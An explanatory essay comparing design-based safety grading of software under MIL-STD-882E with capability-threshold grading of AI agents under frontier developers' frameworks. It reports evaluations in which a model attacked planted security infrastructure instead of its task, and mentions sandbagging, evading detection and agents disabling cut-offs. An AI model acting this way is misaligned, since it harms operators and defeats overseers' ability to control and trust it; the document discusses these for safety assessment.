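# Grading AI agents by what they do or by how they are designed

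## How safety standards assign a grade to software

Checking software takes time and money, so engineers check some software more thoroughly than the rest. Early in a project, they give the software an assurance grade, which sets how much evidence and checking it needs before anyone uses it. Assurance means well-founded confidence that the software will do its job safely. Software that fires an aircraft's ejection seat gets a strict grade and many checks, while software that picks the cabin music gets few or none.

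There are two main ways to choose the grade. In design-based grading, engineers base it on documents that describe what the system controls and who can intervene. In behavioural grading, evaluators base it on what they observe the system can do and tends to do. Safety standards for ordinary software use design-based grading. The companies that build the most advanced AI models largely use behavioural grading, through capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own framework requires stronger safeguards. The two methods can give different grades to AI agents, which are programs that learned their behaviour in training and act on the world through tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a robot arm.

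MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety, is a good example of design-based grading. The standard (US Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012) covers hardware and software from first design to disposal. When a contract cites it without naming particular tasks, the contractor is bound only by the definitions and general requirements, which include the scheme for grading software. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the then new edition, Smith (2012) summarized the scheme in four steps: start from a hazard, work out how much control the software has over it, combine that control with the severity of the possible accident to get an index and a set of tasks, and review whether the project carried out the tasks.

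### Hazard, mishap and severity

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, which the standard calls a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens people, or damages equipment, property or the environment. For example, gas leaking into a boiler room is a hazard because it could cause an explosion, which would be a mishap.

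Severity measures how bad the mishap could be and has four categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental harm, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental harm, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million. It is marginal if it could cause lost work days, moderate and reversible environmental harm, or a loss from $100,000 up to $1 million, and negligible if it falls below that. Because one possible death is enough for the top category, an accident that could kill one technician and an accident that could kill a whole town are both catastrophic, and no later step in the calculation distinguishes them.

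Engineers use a table to look up the risk of a hardware failure from its severity and probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with how much control the software has, because nobody can estimate the failure rate of a single software function as they can for a pump.

### The five software control categories

The software control category is a number from 1 to 5, where 1 means the most control. The standard (paragraph 3.2.38 in the 2012 numbering) defines it by the autonomy, command authority and backup protection of a software function "in context with its system behavior". The grade therefore applies to a function, such as opening a valve, and one program can contain functions with quite different grades.

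Category 1, "autonomous", covers software that controls hardware that could hurt someone, where no operator or other controller has a planned, safe way to notice a fault and step in before a mishap. The accompanying note also includes complex software with many interacting processors and interfaces and time-critical functions.

Category 2 covers semi-autonomous software, which still controls the hardware but leaves enough time for independent safety mechanisms to catch a fault. It also covers software that displays instructions an operator must follow immediately, if a wrong or late message would let the mishap happen, even though this software doesn't control any hardware itself.

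Category 3 of the standard, called "redundant fault tolerant," covers software that issues commands that someone or something else must complete. The system must also have redundant, independent protection for each defined hazardous condition. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also falls in this category if the system has the same kind of protection.

Category 4, "influential", covers software that gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap. Category 5, "no safety impact", covers software that does not control anything hazardous and does not supply or transmit safety information.

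These categories differ mostly in factors outside the software. Whether a function falls in category 1 or 3 depends on the time available, the backups and the person at the console. The notes mention complexity, but none of the five descriptions mentions how skilled the software is or what it tends to do when it has a choice.

### From category to index to tasks

The next step combines severity and control category in a grid called the software safety criticality matrix. Each cell holds a software criticality index from 1 (strictest) to 5.

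| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In every row except the bottom one, a more severe accident brings a stricter index at some point along the row. In the bottom row, category 5, severity makes no difference, so judging that a function has no safety impact removes every safety task. A mistake in that judgement has worse consequences than a mistake anywhere else in the grid.

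The index then sets the level of rigor, which is the depth and breadth of analysis and testing needed to be confident in the function.

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk on record if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements, architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
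| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

Requirements are the written list of what the software must do. Architecture is how its parts fit together, design is how each part works, and code is the program text. These four run from general to specific, and only index 1 requires analysing the code for safety.

The Department of Defense warns against reading the index as a risk score. An index of 1 means that the project has to do the most work before anyone can say whether the software is dangerous, not that it is dangerous. If a project leaves index 1 tasks unfinished, the risk is recorded as High, as the last column of the table shows. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. It seems right to count missing evidence against the project.

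The standard describes the tasks for each index in a single sentence, which leaves out much of the detail. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is a more detailed guide, with a longer table of activities that a project may tailor if both the customer and the developer agree. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly finds little in the standard on specific mitigation strategies for different levels of risk, and draws on the car industry's safety standard for them.

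### One function, graded twice

In this example, a software function opens the gas valve on a large boiler that heats a military base. If it opens the valve at the wrong moment, unlit gas could fill the room, explode and kill somebody. The severity is catastrophic throughout the example.

In the first version of the boiler, the software opens the valve by itself. The gas could ignite within seconds, and the design has no sensor or operator that could catch the fault in time, so the function is in category 1. Together with catastrophic severity, this gives an index of 1, so the project must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

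In the second version, the software can only request that the valve open, and an operator has to press a button to complete the command. Two gas detectors, independent of the software and of each other, can shut off the supply, and a separate flame sensor does the same if the burner fails to light. If these devices cover every hazardous condition on the engineers' list, the function is in category 3 and the index moves from 1 to 2.

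The project no longer has to analyse the code, but it still has to analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and do in-depth testing. If it fails to finish this work, the recorded risk is Serious instead of High. This is a smaller reduction than one might expect from adding an operator, a button and three extra devices. A design with only one independent cut-off, and enough time for it to work, would not have reduced the work or the recorded risk at all, because category 2 with a catastrophic mishap still gives an index of 1.

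The valve software gets a different grade in each boiler, even if the code is identical, because its surroundings differ. This makes sense for a boiler, because a bug in the second version can hurt someone only if a person and several devices all fail to stop it. But the less strict grade is justified only if the operator and the detectors are reliable, and these may exist only in the plans when the engineers assign the grade.

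### Reading the category off the design

In practice, engineers take the category from the design, during a step called functional hazard analysis, though the words "in context with its system behavior" could suggest that somebody grades the system by watching it run. In the guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, analysts first break the system into parts and list everything each part does. For each function, they consider what would follow if it did not happen, malfunctioned, happened out of sequence, or happened at the wrong time. They write down each consequence and give the function the severity of the worst one. Then they trace the function to the part of the software architecture that will carry it out. They choose the control category only after this, and according to the guide, they may need the tracing to choose it.

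The military standard assigns a grade before testing, and that grade determines how much testing the software gets, whereas in behavioural grading evaluators test the software first and base the grade on the results. A project that follows the standard can therefore choose light testing before anyone has seen the software do anything.

The method does take some account of what systems really do. The same guide tells analysts to consider both the system's documented functions and what they themselves think it can do, since a physical component, especially one bought off the shelf, may have functions that nobody wrote down. Analysts should also list what the system must never do, and make sure either that it is unable to do those things or that interlocks prevent them. The standard itself calls for engineers to reconsider the control categories when old software joins a larger group of systems,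 and for a new decision on risk when accident reports or user feedback show that a hazard is worse than people thought.

These precautions work best when somebody can examine a part and list its functions. An engineer can open a radio and find a transmitter that is not listed in the manual. The equivalent is much less clear for a program that learned its abilities in training, because no component of it corresponds to "can write a persuasive email" or "can find a way around a password".

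### The edition in force

The tables above come from the 2012 text and appear to be still in force. The Department issued an amended version, Change 1, on 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), marks it as the most current. The amendments that Hales (2023) listed in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* are new wording on harm to civilians, a related definition, and some tidying of the general requirements. The list does not include changes to the software tables.

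Revision F does not seem to have come out. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited revision E in a safety supplement of 1 May 2026. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare revision F in stages, with a revision G to follow, but only if the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. Some of the pressure for change comes from AI. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* lists autonomous systems and artificial intelligence among the reasons the discipline has to develop further.

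### Learned agents, and what could set their grade

The standard defines software as instructions and data that let a computer calculate or control things, and it includes off-the-shelf products. This definition is broad enough to cover a modern AI system, but the standard's list of definitions omits the four ideas central to the dispute over AI agents.

A learned agent is a system that gets its behaviour from training and acts through tools or equipment. One example is an assistant that reads in your email that a meeting has moved and rebooks your train with your card. A thermostat acts on the world, but it is not a learned agent because it follows a rule that somebody wrote. A translation program trained on millions of sentences is not one either, because it only outputs text.

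Capability is what an agent can do when it is well prompted, equipped and trying. A teenager who usually makes toast for dinner may cook a decent roast if he has a recipe, a full fridge and a guest he wants to impress. The roast shows his capability, which someone watching him for a week of ordinary evenings would have missed.

Propensity is how often an agent does a given thing, under stated conditions, when it could do otherwise. Nearly every driver can break the speed limit, but an insurer would like to know how often a particular driver does it on an empty road at night. The rate will be different when a police car is behind them, so a propensity means little without its conditions.

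Effective authority is the control an agent has over outcomes in practice, regardless of what is documented. Suppose a manager must approve every payment her assistant prepares, and she signs forty of them without reading any. The assistant then controls the money in practice, even though the manager has formal authority over it.

If a learned agent is put in charge of the second boiler, the drawings don't change. The operator still has to press the button and the detectors are still in place, so an engineer working from the design would write down category 3 and an index of 2. An evaluator might find that the agent, given the right tools, can reach the detectors' network. She might also find that it never does so in a thousand ordinary trials, or that it does so in three. Someone who spent a week in the boiler room might see the operator press the button every time, within a second, without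 looking up. All three have learned something true about the same boiler, but the standard's form has room only for the engineer's finding, which raises the question of whose finding should set the grade.

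## The case for grading from the design

The engineer has good reason to grade the boiler from its drawings, because a grade based on behaviour would need an estimate of how often the software fails, and for the most dangerous uses nobody can run enough tests to get one. Section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and says it cannot be based on historical data. Engineers generally write software for one application, so it has no service record. But they can work out its degree of control before the software exists.

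Software also fails differently from a beam or a pipe. A beam that carries ten tonnes will carry six, but a program that handles the inputs 6 and 10 correctly may still crash on 7. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes software failures to particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than to too much of an identifiable stress. A tester therefore can't try the harshest case and assume milder ones are safe. She has to run the software many times under realistic conditions and count the failures.

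### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose the software fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. This is the model that Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from. A tester with n clean runs wants to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention, she looks for the value of p that would give her only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

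(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The evaluator in the boiler room watched a thousand ordinary trials in which the agent never touched the detectors' network. By this formula, she can only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the agent acts twenty times a day, it could still touch the network about once every seventeen days.

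She would need about three million runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million. One failure would raise that to about 4.7 million runs. The military standard's "Improbable" level begins at roughly one in a million, and even at that level a catastrophic mishap counts as a Medium risk.

Three million runs may be feasible for some agents. If each run takes ten minutes, one copy of the agent would need 57 years, but a thousand copies could finish in three weeks. But somebody has to decide whether each run went well, and Butler and Finelli note that, because of this, a test often takes much longer than the run. For an agent that writes emails and moves money, somebody could have to judge three million records of what the agent did.

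The requirement for civil airliners is far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite it as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is over 1.1 million years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

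They allow an exception for software that acts rarely and is quick to test. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same target takes only about sixteen days of testing. But agents that take many steps to finish a task are usually slow to test, so this exception probably applies to few of them.

### Fixing faults and testing again

Fixing each fault as it appears makes software more reliable, but the returns diminish. Statisticians predict the improvement with reliability growth models, which Littlewood and Strigini think work well for modest targets. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. That improvement of less than four times took almost twelve times as much total running time.

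Testers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, and are harder to find and less rewarding to fix. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time again. Retraining an agent seems likely to create the same problem, since clean runs of the old version are little evidence about the new one.

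All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini write that reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that testers cannot use measurements from one environment to predict reliability in a different one. This seriously limits what testing can show about a general-purpose agent, because its users keep giving it new kinds of tasks.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

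The argument is sometimes taken too far, though. The 3/n bound limits how much reassurance a clean record can give, which is a good reason not to relax a grade because the tests went well. It doesn't justify ignoring a test that went badly, since a single bad run is enough to show that an agent can do something dangerous. The bound also doesn't show that the design documents are accurate.

### What an interlock adds

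An interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds, can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a failure is rare. Suppose 3,000 clean runs show that the agent wrongly opens the valve at most once in 1,000 runs, and 3,000 further tests show that the gas cut-off fails at most once in 1,000 times. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing together is at most about one in a million. Establishing that limit this way takes 6,000 tests instead of three million, although the confidence that both bounds hold is closer to 90% than 95%.

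The saving depends on the agent and the cut-off failing independently. Butler and Finelli examined a similar idea, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the versions vote. They concluded that no experiment can show that the versions fail independently at the levels required. Independence is easier to believe for a mechanical cut-off, which has much less in common with an agent than a second program does. But the saving disappears if the same power cut disables both, or if the agent can disable the cut-off.

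### Lowering the agent's control

Neural networks provide a further argument for the design approach. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) makes this argument for US Navy weapons. The project must analyse the code of software at the strictest index, such as the boiler software that opens the valve by itself. One accepted technique, modified condition/decision coverage, involves showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

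This works on a program made of explicit rules, such as "open the valve if the pressure is low and the flame is lit". A neural network's behaviour instead comes from a huge set of numbers that training adjusted, and no line of its code corresponds to such a rule. Nagy and colleagues conclude that a project probably could not complete the strictest set of tasks for a learned function. Testing every possible input is also impractical, because it would take too long even for small systems.

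They propose giving the function less control. For a function that commands dangerous hardware and could cause a catastrophe, category 3 is the best a project can achieve. The project then no longer has to analyse the code, as with the second boiler.

To work out the details, they invented a system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to a recipient, riding part of the way on pickup trucks and walking the rest. An image-recognition network picks out the recipient, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. They found that the usual hazard analysis could identify the severity, control category and index without any changes, because none of these depends on whether the function uses AI. They added questions about whether the function needs AI at all and whether it needs to act alone. The developer has to document whether a person or conventional hardware or software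 could check the function. If not, the developer must describe the function's weaknesses and where its training data came from.

A follow-up, *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), proposed making this part of the contract. A developer would have to explain why a lower level of autonomy could not meet the requirements.

This was an exercise on a fictional system, and the team was still building it when they published, so it shows how one would apply the method, but not whether the method prevents accidents.

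The obvious objection is that the method rewards a project for writing down a more favourable number. The project couldn't do the required analysis, so it changed the category and no longer has to, although the network is as hard to understand as before. The change also doesn't remove the whole difficulty, because Index 2 still requires analysis of the design and architecture. Nagy and colleagues list as an open question what such analysis could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

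The reply is that the category should change only if the machinery around the network changes. Category 3 depends on redundant, independent protection, and the military standard requires the project to verify that its protections exist and work. The standard also ranks engineered devices as more effective than warnings, and warnings as more effective than procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards, so a project that only tells the operator to be careful has not earned the lower grade.

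I think the reply works well for a gas cut-off.

Such a device stops the gas whatever the network does, and a technician can test it thoroughly because it has only one job. The reply is weaker when the protection is a person approving each action, because that person may stop paying attention. It also depends on engineers being able to list the hazardous conditions in advance, which is feasible for a valve but much harder for an agent with a web browser.

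### Autonomy as a choice

The Navy paper treats control as something a designer can reduce. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) extends this idea to agents that run on large language models. It defines autonomy as how far developers designed an agent to work without its user, and treats it as separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy, while a simple one that does sums in the background all day has high autonomy.

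Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. To illustrate it, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and ask the agent at each level to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How they share the work | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The agent suggests searches and summarizes reports |
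| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent | The agent asks for a password |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

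Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument that it stays at or below that level. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would need renewing.

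Besides reading the documents, the certifier would run the agent, first without any help from a user and then with gradually more, until the agent reached a set success rate. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. Feng and colleagues regard code inspection as only a preliminary check, because it misses how the agent and user interact. Their proposal therefore supports the idea that designers can choose an agent's autonomy, but it doesn't support grading the agent without watching it.

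They also point out that if a level 4 agent can earn money on its own once a user clicks "approve", it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that doesn't ask for approval. A lower level reduces risk only if the user considers the request.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the five levels but argue that designers can't choose an agent's autonomy separately from what it can affect. When people check an agent less often, they catch fewer of its mistakes, so its designers should restrict what it can do. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries can safely run unattended if it can't change official records.

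Distinguishing checkpoints from escalation is useful for grading. At a checkpoint, the agent always stops for a person at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. With escalation, the agent decides when to ask a person for help. An engineer can confirm from the design that a checkpoint exists, but has to observe the agent's behaviour to tell whether it escalates when it should.

### Reading autonomy from the code

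In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried grading agents without running them. They read the orchestration code, the ordinary software that passes messages between a language model, its tools and its user. Unlike the model, this code has explicit settings that a person can look up.

They studied applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents, and scored each as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes. The two impact attributes are what actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it. The three oversight attributes are whether the interactions between agents have a fixed order or a limit, how often the agents consult a person, and how well people can see what is happening. One setting, for example, controls whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never.

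Three researchers scored ten applications, including AutoGen Studio, Composio and GPT-Academic. Eight got the higher score for actions, generally because they could run code, which lets an agent do almost anything software can do. Seven got the higher score for environment, and seven for human involvement. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protected container. Such findings are valuable because a reviewer can make them with little effort, before the agent can do any harm.

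The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks. This is a serious weakness for a safety grade, because the actions an agent can take matter more than almost anything else about it. Ten applications are also too few to show how well the method would work on agents in general.

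Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection misses behaviour that appears only in complex environments, how an agent adjusts to what users say, its dependence on outside data or networks, and how its actions change its surroundings over time. Even a setting that requires human input can be misleading, because one agent may talk to the user while several others work unsupervised. The scores also leave out the model, so replacing a weak model with a much stronger one would not change them if the code stayed the same.

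### Driving automation

Design-based grading is already used for cars. SAE J3016, a standard from an international engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. As Cihon and colleagues summarize it, the levels depend on where the system can drive, who is responsible for the driving, and who takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a human takes over if something goes wrong. At Level 4, the system handles those problems itself. At Level 5, there are also no limits on where it can drive.

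J3016 assigns the level by the maker's design intent, on the grounds that no set of tests could determine it conclusively. This has legal consequences in California, where a company needs a permit to test cars on public roads at Level 3 or above, but not at Level 2. In late 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets, part of the package it sold as Full Self-Driving, was Level 2 and would remain so on final release.

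Tesla argued that the driver had to supervise constantly and that the feature could not handle every situation on the road. Critics such as the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen replied that Tesla had publicly promised cars that would drive themselves. In their view, this made the feature an unfinished Level 4 system that customers were testing without a permit.

In January 2022, the department said it was reconsidering its position. It later pursued a separate case over advertising, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers. That decision did not reclassify the feature.

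Both sides of the classification dispute appealed to design intent but reached different levels for the same car. Tesla relied on the driver's assigned role, while its critics relied on what the company said it was building. A gas cut-off is easier to grade by, because an inspector can check whether it is there and works. An intention is much harder to inspect, especially when the company declaring it avoids a permit by choosing the lower level.

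## The case for grading from demonstrated capability and propensity

An engineer can check a gas cut-off against its drawing because somebody decided what the device should do and wrote it down. The developer of a general-purpose AI model chooses the data and the training tasks, but nobody writes a list of what the finished model can do, so the developer has to find out by testing it.

A model can do more in a test than the task requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra, then an unreleased model, had to turn the flaws into working attacks. Along the way it found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported.

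The same model is also used in many designs. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI released in February 2026, runs in the cloud in an isolated container, with no network access unless the user turns it on. On a user's own computer, it runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change, but the user can approve commands that run outside the sandbox with full access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), users can also give the agent access to a few chosen websites or the whole internet, one project at a time. Somebody grading from the design would have to grade each of these set-ups and every product that other companies build on the model, even though the model has the same ability to exploit a security flaw in all of them.

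Showing that a model has an ability can also take far fewer runs than showing that a failure is rare, because a single working attack proves that the model can write one.

How dangerous an agent is depends on its propensity to cause harm as well as its ability. OpenAI also tested its models' propensity, by taking the hardest tasks from a hacking test and planting security infrastructure nearby that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, although it is the better hacker. An evaluator who measured only capability would rank Astra as more dangerous and miss that Sol was far more likely to attack the wrong target.

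Astra's result of zero attempts is more reassuring if it comes from more tests. After 300 tests without an attempt, for instance, an evaluator could put the rate of attempts below about 1%, but only for conditions like those tested.

### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to cause severe harm, and what it must then do. The process begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to that harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far higher than that of the military standard, which classes a boiler explosion that kills one technician as catastrophic. OpenAI leaves smaller harms to other parts of its safety work.

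OpenAI closely tracks a capability if it meets five conditions. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that meet these conditions are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind that has no ready precedent.

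| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole cycle of making a biological threat without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal |
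| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Unlike the software control categories, these definitions say nothing about an operator, a backup device or the time available to step in.

Testers then evaluate the model, trying to get as much out of it as a determined attacker could. They use its strongest settings, the best available harness (the software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts) and a version that almost never refuses. When OpenAI interprets its biology tests, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model doesn't look less capable than it is. The company still treats the result as a lower bound because of the elicitation gap, the difference between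 what a model does in tests and what it can do.

Most of these tests run automatically, and each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI can order what it calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model.

The scores are only one factor in setting the level. They go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with everything else it knows, including how good the tests were. The group recommends a decision to the chief executive or a delegate, who can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the result, and the board can reverse it. So the company that wants to release the model also assigns its level, much as Tesla declared the level of its own cars.

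The level determines the safeguards. A High model needs strict security while OpenAI develops it. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs protection against misuse before outsiders can use it. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection, which Version 2 (2025) doesn't do.

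Design matters again at this stage. To show that a High model is safe enough, OpenAI may argue that the model has no access to the channels it would need to do harm, or that people and monitoring software would stop it in time. A gas cut-off is a similar protection. Under the military standard, the cut-off lowers the grade, whereas under OpenAI's framework it would count as a safeguard and the model would stay High. This is an advantage for a model that thousands of companies will build on, because anyone who uses the model without the safeguard still has the High grade as a warning.

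These thresholds can miss agents that are dangerous but not very capable. A mediocre agent that directly controls the first boiler's valve could kill somebody without coming near any threshold.

### Where propensity counts

OpenAI's framework does not use propensity to set the High or Critical level. It considers propensity when judging safeguards, where a record of following instructions and not deceiving people can help show that a High model is safe to use. It also refers to a model's "ability and propensity" in two areas that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds: sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards.

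A good reason not to lower an agent's level for good behaviour is that malicious users supply the bad intention themselves, and anyone who steals the model can retrain it. Propensity matters more where the worry is that the model will cause harm unprompted.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, comes closer to grading on propensity. Its three tiers for loss of control take account of a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential to act without permission, but they mostly describe abilities. For example, a model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection, whether or not it tends to do so. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory.

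The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access a model has) as sources of risk. Companies that sign it must define their risk tiers by capability and may add propensity. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did the same in version 2, which version 3 has since replaced. Under version 2, whether a model might pursue goals of its own came up only in the case for its safeguards.

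### Assigning a level because nobody can exclude it

A developer often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it classified the model as High as a precaution and applied the High safeguards.

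The reasoning rests on three skills that OpenAI found in every severely harmful cyberattack of the relevant kind: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI tests each skill under easier conditions than a real attack. The test for finding flaws uses hacking puzzles with attack paths scripted in advance. Cyber Range, which tests automation, simulates a whole network but has no defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack. CVE-Bench, which measures consistency, covers only web applications.

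A model that fails any one of these tests is probably below High, but a model that passes all three may still not be High. Similarly, someone who can't swim ten lengths of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who can swim ten lengths may still be unable to swim the Channel.

GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, although it did no better on the puzzles and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a gain of about three successes in 102 attempts, and a cut-off score can turn a difference that small into a new level.

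The label affected how OpenAI released the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back unrestricted access for high-risk cybersecurity work and set up a programme for vetted professionals. OpenAI also delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

OpenAI has since described the practice more generally in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, saying that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The military standard treats uncertainty similarly by assigning a High risk to unfinished index 1 work.

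This gives a developer a reason to build better tests, since it can skip the safeguards if a test rules out High. But it also gives the developer a reason to prefer tests that are too hard, because a dangerous model can fail them and look safe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay from April 2025, suggested adding a safety buffer to test results to allow for what better testing would find.

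### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was cautious about the model's hacking ability, but critics said it had skipped another requirement. When OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting deceptively or escaping control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

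This could also be a legal matter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines that could reach millions of dollars. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

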